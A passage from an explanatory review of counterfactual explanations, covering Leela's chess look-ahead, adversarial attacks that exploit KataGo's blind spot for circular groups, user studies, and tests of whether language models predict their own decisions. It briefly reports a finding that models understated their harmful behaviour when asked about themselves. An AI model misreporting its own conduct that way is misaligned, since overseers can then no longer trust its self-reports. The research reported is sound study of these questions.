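*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using about 2,200 puzzles for the seventh. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, for example when the opponent captures the piece that just moved.

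In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, and almost absent when the fourth and fifth moves shared one. The third move's effect depended similarly on the two moves before it, which suggests the network uses the same mechanism at different distances into the future. A probe read the seventh move poorly, though still better than from a random network.

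Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles with two good lines to which Leela gave about equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. Leela's choice of first move therefore seems to depend partly on how each line continues. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

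### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They applied the network's output stage to each earlier layer's activations, a technique called the logit lens, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they called forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

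They then repeated the patching experiment on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again stood out in the middle layers, though the effects were somewhat smaller because the winning move started with a lower probability. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network had therefore computed much the same information as usual but gave a different move a higher probability.

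The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured this preference by calculating how much each layer's move probabilities favoured moves that improve Stockfish's hand-written scores for king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

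To test whether this preference was responsible, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in layer 13, chosen to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, much more than random changes of the same size did.

But the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved, so it must do more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them anyway. The evidence that late layers override correct moves is stronger than the evidence that a preference for safety explains most of these overrides.

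The training target doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Someone who looked only at the network's chosen moves would conclude that it hadn't found these solutions, so a counterfactual that compares outputs can miss a computation that the network carried out.

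### One or two meaningless stones

Jenner and colleagues chose edits that make a winning move fail. Lan and colleagues, whose search method for Go was described earlier, looked for edits that shouldn't matter but still change a program's output. They tested four Go programs on 99 games and counted an attack on a game as successful if it worked on at least one position from that game.

One kind of attack succeeded if the added stones made the program choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Against KataGo's network without search, one added stone was enough in 70% of games, and one or two were enough in 92%. When KataGo searched for 50 steps per move, the attack still worked in 68% of the 19 games tested. The paper's abstract gives 58% for such losing moves, but the detailed results give that figure for wrong evaluations.

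In one example, Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo finds this move. After the researchers add one meaningless stone of each colour, KataGo instead plays at E11 to save four of its own stones. Amateur players recognised as mistakes all of the sampled losing moves that networks made without search, and 70% of those that programs made with search.

These percentages show that serious mistakes exist close to positions from most games, but not that such mistakes are common. To look for losing moves by KataGo playing without search, the attack ran the network about 128,000 times per game on average.

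The pairs also leave the cause unclear, because the added stones change the move history as well as the board. The network receives these stones as the latest moves, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied heavily on that information. When they averaged its outputs for the original history and a reordered one, the success rate on the 19 games fell from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that such inputs are unrealistic, because the history implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move.

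### Groups that form a circle

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training an opponent that could play only ordinary legal moves. It learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

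The opponent is otherwise a weak player, and an author who was new to Go beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group is alive if its owner can keep it from being captured. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network works out a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a circle, this information may return to its starting point undetected, so that the network counts the same liberties several times and evaluates a doomed group as alive.

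To study the effect of the circle, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differ by one or two stones:

| Position | Edit | Effect on the circle | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand, with a doomed group | Two neighbouring stones switch colours | Completes or breaks it | No change in score, liberties or best moves |
| From a human's game against KataGo, with a doomed group | One stone switches colour | Completes or breaks it | Score changes by at most one point |
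| Based on a game against the trained opponent, with a living group | One stone moves by one point | Completes it or leaves a gap | No change in score or best moves |
| Control, based on the same game | One stone moves by one point | None, because it is already broken | None |

For the two positions with doomed groups, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the complete and broken circles very differently. The edits didn't change whether the groups could survive or how many liberties they had, so the evaluations depended on something that shouldn't matter.

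The activations suggested that the circle was the cause. Layer 26 computes 256 grids of numbers, each covering the whole board. Two or three of these grids differed strongly between the complete and broken circles. The difference was weaker for the living group and absent in the control, so moving any stone was not enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may not start in these grids.

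This suggests that KataGo's network uses a method for evaluating whether groups are alive that works for ordinary shapes but fails on circles, which are rare in normal play. The pairs fit Wu's hypothesis, but they don't test whether the network counts liberties twice, because any method that fails on circles could produce the same result.

The pairs helped to isolate the feature responsible for the weakness, but three pairs and a control are also too few to show how widespread it is. The evidence that it is general comes from complete games. Without further training, the opponent also beat two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

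A search for the smallest change to an ordinary position would probably have missed this feature, because building a circle takes many stones. A single edit is enough to break an existing circle, but a researcher has to know to start from a position that contains one.

### Did retraining remove the weakness?

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. Wu made many of these positions by hand as contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The original opponent then lost all 400 games against a May 2023 network that used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing circular groups.

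Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. One consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer. Each defence still lost many games to newly trained opponents that used circular groups:

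| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attack, on the network after its nine rounds of training, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but 4% at 4,096.

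The successful attacks used circles of different sizes, in different places, or with different stones inside them. Human players find these differences minor, but KataGo's defences against one kind of circle often failed against another. With a modest amount of search, the ninth-round network could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds but still lost to new variants. Training on circular positions had taught it to handle particular kinds of circle, but not the general rule that a circle doesn't give a group extra liberties. Winston's program could learn a condition from a single near miss, but its descriptions already contained the relevant relation.

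The transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo's self-play training a likely remaining candidate, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether 2026 networks have the same weakness. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the 78% loss rate suggests that switching to a transformer would not fix the weakness by itself.

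## Do people learn a model's rule from counterfactuals?

The researchers who studied KataGo's mistakes chose their own pairs of positions and looked inside the network. Most people who use an AI system get a few counterfactuals and have to work out the model's rule on their own. Experiments suggest that counterfactuals can help people get better results from a model and notice what it ignores, but there is much less evidence that they help people predict what it will do next.

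Researchers often measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two common tests. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. A stricter test gives people new inputs without explanations, so they can pass only if they know something that holds beyond the explained cases.

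### Feeding imaginary animals

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used an online game to test whether people can discover a hidden rule. Players feed a herd of aliens called shubs up to six leaves of each of five plants. A decision tree predicts from each meal how well the herd will do, and the game adds or removes up to ten shubs accordingly. Because shubs are invented, players can't rely on prior knowledge of what they eat.

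In the first experiment, growth increased with the number of leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5. Players chose 12 meals, and after every second meal they saw a summary of their last two choices and the results. One group also saw a counterfactual for each choice, a changed meal that would have worked better.

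After excluding inattentive players, Kuhl and colleagues analysed 39 people in the first experiment and 43 in the second. In the first, herds grew for the players with counterfactuals, while no player without them had raised the herd above its minimum of two animals by the last meal. The difference was statistically significant from the ninth meal onward. In the easier second experiment, some players without counterfactuals improved too, but those with counterfactuals were significantly ahead from the fifth meal. The effect of counterfactuals on herd growth over time, measured by partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1), was 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.44 in the second.

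In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest meal that would have worked better. The other saw only meals from the tree's training data, which the researchers counted as plausible. This time, plant 2 helped if the meal met the condition on either plant 4 or plant 5.

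The group shown the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger herds than the group shown plausible ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.03), and the groups differed significantly only in the last two meals. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 people recruited, because quality checks removed 16 from the plausible group and 10 from the other. These exclusions may have affected the comparison.

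Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausible counterfactuals were harder to use because they differed more from what players had chosen. Players new to the alien world also can't tell which meals are typical there. Plausibility might matter more in a domain people know.

### Good results without the rule

After each game, players marked which plants had mattered and which had not. The table shows how many of the five plants they classified correctly on each question. Random answers would average 2.5.

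| Experiment | Group | Plants that mattered | Plants that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, three relevant plants | No counterfactuals | 1.90 | 2.42 |
| | Counterfactuals | 3.00 | 3.21 |
| Second, two relevant plants | No counterfactuals | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| | Counterfactuals | 3.18 | 2.82 |
| Closest or plausible | Closest | 2.85 | 3.13 |
| | Plausible | 3.21 | 3.18 |

Counterfactuals improved these answers only in the first experiment. In the second, players with counterfactuals had much larger herds but were no better at identifying which plants mattered. In the comparison of two kinds of counterfactual, the more successful group was also no better at this, and its answers were not significantly better than chance.

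Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that the score is crude. In the second experiment, everyone who received counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the other group, but the total score does not show this difference.

Players can succeed without knowing the rule because each counterfactual gives them a meal that works. Suppose that, in the first experiment, someone feeds the herd five leaves of plant 2, two of plant 4 and one of plant 5. The closest successful meal has four leaves of plant 5 and is otherwise the same. The player can serve that meal for the rest of the game. The counterfactual shows that plant 5 matters, but it leaves plant 4 unchanged because the amount was already right, and plants 1 and 3 unchanged because they are irrelevant. The player can't tell these two reasons apart, just as the white law students couldn't learn from their counterfactuals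 that the network used race.

A player can do well by finding one good meal, without knowing the rule that would let them judge all 16,807 possible meals. The chess players who solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps may also have done so without learning the model's rule.

### Finding the agent that can't see its ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) instead asked people to find a defective agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an Atari game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens. The defective agent received screens with its own ship masked out. It still scored about as well as the normal agent, and people couldn't reliably identify it by watching it play.

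The researchers built a generator that alters a screen to match a different action:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A second network tries to predict the agent's action from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make that impossible.
2. The generator learns to rebuild the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to restore whatever on the screen is connected with the action.
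3. To produce a changed screen, the computer looks for a small change to the agent's activations that favours another action. It then gives the generator the new action probabilities together with the original 16 numbers.

For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method searched 25 million real game screens. Among those where the agent chose a different action, it picked the one with activations most similar to the original screen's.

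Sixty people, 30 for each method, watched a video of both agents and said which one was defective. They then studied ten explained screens per agent and answered again:

| | Generated screens | Nearest real screens |
|---|---|---|
| Found the defective agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found it afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the object it couldn't see | 60% | 17% |

Nobody had named the exact defect from the videos, and guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The drop from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real screens clearly didn't help. They often differed from the original in many ways. In one, the defective agent's ship had moved, which hid what people were supposed to notice.

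The generated screens worked well for this task, though few seem to have been valid counterfactuals. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later ran the generator on the same two agents. The changed screens led to the requested action only 18% of the time for the normal agent and 17% for the defective one.

Huber and colleagues point out that people could find the defect by noticing that the ship stayed in place in all the screens generated for the defective agent. People also saw the changes highlighted and a chart of the objects they had thought each agent paid attention to. The experiment shows that a set of altered screens can reveal what an agent ignores, even if most of those screens don't correctly explain its individual decisions.

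### Telling strategies apart

Huber and colleagues' own method, GANterfactual-RL, is the translation generator mentioned earlier. During training, each changed screen has to meet three requirements:

- A second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish it from a real screen.
- The discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's actions, assigns it the requested action.
- Translating it back to the original action restores the original screen.

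The discriminator only approximates the agent, so a screen can meet all three requirements and still not be valid. The researchers measured validity for the two Space Invaders agents and for three agents that play Pacman, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts:

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
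| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 53% | 17% |
| Pacman, ordinary score | 59% | 28% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% |

Part of the improvement came from better training data. Huber and colleagues removed duplicate screens and balanced the number of examples for each action. Without these and related steps, validity for the first Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

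They then tested whether people could recognise the strategies of the three Pacman agents. The agent trained on the ordinary score mainly pursued ghosts that had turned blue, which are worth the most points. The second focused on power pills and the third on avoiding ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five screens with the actions it chose and selected the objects most important to its strategy.

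People without counterfactuals identified an average of 0.8 out of three strategies. The average was 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL, which was significantly better than either alternative. The groups had 30, 28 and 23 members after exclusions. Among other reasons, people were excluded if they never looked at a counterfactual. This could only apply to the two groups that received counterfactuals, so those groups may have ended up with more attentive people.

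Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, first to score points and then to survive. Counterfactuals didn't improve these choices. Huber and colleagues explain that people need to know the game as well as the agents' strategies. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, although an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either. Average satisfaction was 3.77 out of 5 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with Olson and colleagues' method.

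Neither study asked people to predict an agent's next action. Olson and colleagues avoided that task because earlier research had found that people struggled with it even when given explanations, sometimes doing worse than random guessing.

### Predicting decisions on new cases

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether people could predict an app's decisions about who is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten. Participants studied 16 cases with explanations, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new ones.

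Some participants received counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. Others received causal explanations with the same content, for example that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units. Two more groups saw the same cases presented as decisions about whether chemicals were safe to handle, with each feature replaced by a technical term such as pH. The rule was the same, but few people would have had any beliefs about it in this form.

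The 177 participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" explanations, but predicted equally accurately with both. Accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. All the cases were close to the limit, which made them hard. The counterfactuals used only "more" or "fewer", without an amount, so participants couldn't learn from them where the limit was. Every group received explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind helped.

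In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. When the app's answer was "safe", their decisions matched it more often after counterfactuals than after "because" explanations, but when it was "unsafe", they matched it less often.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 participants work with a random forest that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. One group received no explanations. The others received attribution scores, the closest counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. Every counterfactual described how the house would have to differ for the model to price it 50,000 lower.

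For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's price and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the house's features and had to estimate both the true price and the model's price. After each of these houses, they learned both prices and saw any explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the model's prices.

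Interval counterfactuals did help with other tasks. Participants who received them estimated the true prices of the first 20 houses better than the group without explanations, while the improvement with ordinary counterfactuals was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). For a final set of 30 houses, participants could make their own estimate or leave it to the model. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all the features. Röber and colleagues call interval counterfactuals superior to the other types, though the differences between the types of explanation were not significant.

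The study's design may have made it harder for participants to learn to predict the model's prices. Röber and colleagues didn't allow the counterfactuals to change a house's postcode area, energy efficiency or monument status, so participants couldn't learn from them how these features affected the model's price. The researchers also acknowledge that online participants may have lacked the motivation for such a demanding task.

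Two other studies give little reason to expect large gains from counterfactuals. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) compared counterfactuals for single cases with counterfactuals for groups of cases. Accuracy improved between training and testing in all conditions, and modestly more with group explanations, but people had done well from the start, which left little room for improvement. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) examined loan decisions and found that people understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on features.

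### Why the results differ

The Alien Zoo probably succeeded partly because its hidden rule was simple. Only two or three of the five plants mattered, and the rule fits in a sentence, while the random forest combined ten features through many trees. A few examples reveal much more about a rule when its form is simple, which is also true when reconstructing models from counterfactuals.

Kuhl and colleagues emphasise feedback and contrast their results with an earlier study by Lim and colleagues, in which explanations about abstract features called A, B and C didn't help people. Participants in that study saw all the explanations before a separate test, whereas zoo players had a goal and could try out each suggestion straight away. This may have helped the zoo players, but regular feedback isn't enough on its own. Participants in the housing study also received feedback after each prediction,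 and counterfactuals still made no measurable difference.

The comparison group's information may matter more. In the first zoo experiment, only about 12% of possible meals met the conditions on plants 4 and 5. Players without counterfactuals saw only the results of their own meals and might never find a good one, while the other group regularly saw examples of better meals. In the housing study, everyone saw the model's prices for a range of houses, so counterfactuals added less. Researchers could separate the value of the contrast from the value of extra examples by showing the comparison group the same number of successful meals, chosen without regard to what the player had just tried.

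People can also predict a model's decisions from prior beliefs, without learning its rule. The alcohol and chemical apps followed the same rule, so people were probably more accurate about alcohol because of what they already knew about drinking. Celar and Byrne tested this with 370 more people by reversing all the apps' decisions. Accuracy, still measured by agreement with the app, was now lower for alcohol than for chemicals. Familiarity helped people predict the app only when its decisions matched what they already believed.

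Explanations of a model can also affect people's beliefs about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) compared people who saw only a system's prediction with people who also saw a counterfactual. The second group gave higher estimates of how much acting on a feature would change the real outcome. The difference disappeared when the researchers added a corrective note. Without such a note, people may mistake a counterfactual about the model for a fact about the world.

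## Can language models give reliable counterfactuals for their own answers?

The counterfactuals in those experiments came from search programs and trained generators. A user can ask a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, for one directly. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as having a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to change for the answer to be "low risk", and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough.

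This reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and a researcher can test it in three steps:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. In the same conversation, ask for a changed input that would have led to the other answer.
3. Start a new conversation and give the model only the changed input.

The new conversation is necessary to keep the model's earlier answer from influencing the next one. The counterfactual is valid if step 3 produces the requested answer, and minimal if no valid input is closer to the original. Checking minimality is harder because the researcher also needs the model's answers to all closer inputs.

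### Too far or not far enough

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this check possible by using three tasks with few possible inputs:

| Question for the model | Features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost over $1.5 million? | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
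| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The researchers recorded each model's answer to every input, so they could look up the closest valid counterfactual. The answers didn't need to be correct, because the counterfactuals described the model's behavior rather than real houses or patients.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over all features. The number of bedrooms runs from 1 to 5, so adding one bedroom to a house changes one of the four features by 1/4 of its range, which gives a distance of about 0.06. The excess distance is how much farther the model's counterfactual is from the original house than the closest valid one is.

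The study covered seven models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the results for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering:

| Task | Valid, any change allowed | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

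An excess distance of 0.42 is like enlarging a house from 500 to 10,000 square feet and adding two bathrooms, on top of the change needed. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. Almost any model would classify that house as expensive, so the counterfactual reveals little about where o3's own boundary lies.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to change their own answers. Between 10% and 67% of their counterfactuals were valid, depending on the model and task. The models found a closest counterfactual 14.9% of the time on average, compared with 2.9% when any change was allowed, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The small excess distances in the last column make these results look better than they are, because they include only valid counterfactuals,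 and a very small edit is valid only if the original input was already near the boundary.

An invalid counterfactual is worse than a distant one because a doctor who relied on it would wrongly believe that a certain blood pressure changes the model's answer.

### Why larger models did better on text

Larger models seem more reliable when the input is ordinary text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether a passage supported a statement, then edited the text to reverse their own answer. The table shows how often the edit worked, averaged over three ways of asking:

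| Task | Llama, smallest to largest | Qwen, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% to 89% | 12% to 87% |
| Passages and statements | 20% to 88% | 51% to 94% |

Each doubling in model size came with an increase of about 12 percentage points. The share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as relevant also rose with model size, from 26–34% in the smallest models to 50–58% in the largest.

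Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But a model can reverse its answer using general knowledge of the task, without any information about how it made the prediction. The example in their instructions changes a review that calls a film dull and predictable into one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. Replacing all the criticism with praise would change any competent model's answer. Running the edited reviews through other models would show how much of the success comes from this general knowledge.

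The study also couldn't strictly test whether edits were minimal, because nobody can check every possible text. It instead measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, which depended only weakly on model size. In the tasks where Mayne and colleagues knew the closest counterfactual, they found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

How the model was asked made a modest difference. Edits reversed the answer 65% of the time on average when the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and 62% when a separate request stated that answer. A third version asked the model to list the decisive words and then change only those. It usually produced the edits closest to the original text and the best agreement with human annotators, but its edits reversed the answer only 63% of the time. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this version makes explanations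 less faithful, which is true only in comparison with keeping the first answer in the conversation. Their results show that edits can look more convincing to people without being noticeably more reliable.

### Explanations of chess moves

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether a model's written explanation of a chess move contains enough information to identify the move. A program removed all explicit mentions of moves from the explanation. A second language model then used the position and the remaining text to guess which move the first model chose.

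For 50 endgame puzzles, the explanations came from GPT-4.1-mini. With Llama 3.3 70B as the decoder, the guesses were correct this often:

| Given to the decoder | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% |
| Position and explanation without moves | 7.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% |

The small gain from the explanation without moves could be due to chance. On a larger set of 200 puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the decoder, recovered its own moves 38% to 40% of the time. But it also received the position, so it may often have just chosen the same move again.

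Using the right chess terms did not guarantee a good move either. In pawn endings, the move matched the puzzle's solution in 14% of cases when the explanation used a typical term for such positions, such as "opposition", and in 11% when it did not. The decoder recovered the move from 55% of the explanations with such a term and from 26% of those without one.

In a smaller experiment, Parfenova took 25 puzzles and moved one king or pawn in each to create slightly different legal positions. A small model, Mistral-7B, then chose and explained a move for each version:

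| Effect of moving the king or pawn | Result |
|---|---|
| The model chose a different move | 96% of versions |
| The decoder guessed a different move | 82% of versions |
| The decoder's guess went from right to wrong, or the reverse | 0% of versions |
| Average similarity of the explanations, from 0 to 1 | 0.20 |

Parfenova concludes that the moves respond to small changes on the board, but that the link between those changes and what a decoder can recover from the explanations is less clear. The decoder comparison is weak because the decoder was so rarely right that its success rate could not fall much. The explanations did change considerably. Moving a king can change which move is best, so a different move isn't a sign of inconsistency.

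Here the researcher chose the edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can identify which edits would change its move. In a chess version of the house-price test, researchers could ask a model for the smallest edit that would change its move, then check the answer by running the model on all 768 one-square changes.

### Does the model not know, or does it write bad edits?

A model may have no usable knowledge of where its answers switch, or it may have this knowledge but fail to turn it into a good edit, for example because it can't calculate distances. Mayne and colleagues tested the second possibility by asking models which of four houses was closest to a given one. The models that don't reason at length were right only 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may explain some of their failures. But o3 was always right and still failed to find most of its closest counterfactuals.

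When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every wording, so unstable answers weren't the main problem either.

The written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, suggested that the model wasn't attempting the right task. In 30 examples, it compared possible edits but considered only what makes houses expensive in general, not what it would answer itself. When the researchers told it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions they examined were wrong. This suggests that the model failed more because it didn't know how it would answer than because it edited poorly.

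In a cleaner test, someone else writes the edit and the model only has to say whether its answer would change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of such questions from experiments on real conversations. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and gave the wrong range for a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b". The model is then asked whether renaming the inputs would change its description.

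Two Qwen models became substantially better at answering these questions after training on them, even for conversations from a new source. The untrained models had therefore been missing something they could learn, although the task didn't require them to write any edits. But the trained models only did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider. In a further test with two small models, a model trained on data about the other predicted it as well as the other predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use but an outside observer can't.

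Writing out an explanation seems to add to the difficulty. When the same researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations, the models often confidently stated specific counterfactuals that were wrong. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behaviour but misled strong ones.

### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Self-explanations can still be useful without being exact. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar case from real data that differed in at most two features. The researchers measured how much the explanation helped with

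gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the share of errors it removes, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer reduced the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that self-knowledge gives a small advantage.

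Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are more sceptical. They asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared the answers with the models' actual behaviour. The models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted that behaviour as well as their answers about themselves did. Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge, and models understated their harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves.

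Some training methods seem to produce knowledge specific to the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, among other things, how removing part of an input would change an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. This conflicts with the result of Karvonen and colleagues, whose edits were much more varied than the removal of a planted hint.

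In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a cue, such as a suggested answer, would change its response. The correct answers in the training data described the model as it was before training, but its behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where this shift changed the correct answer, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. They did so only if the training also kept the model's ordinary responses close to the original ones.

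Activation patching, the technique used on Leela's chess network, suggested that this is because the response and the explanation seem to share much of their computation. Replacing activations tended to shift both together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without that constraint. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes another training signal, which scores an explanation by how well it lets an outside observer predict the model's behaviour.

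None of this requires a model to observe its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage in self-prediction to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. These later studies didn't repeat the test of smallest changes, so we don't know whether o3's successors, or models trained to predict themselves, would pass it.

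### Testing the edits

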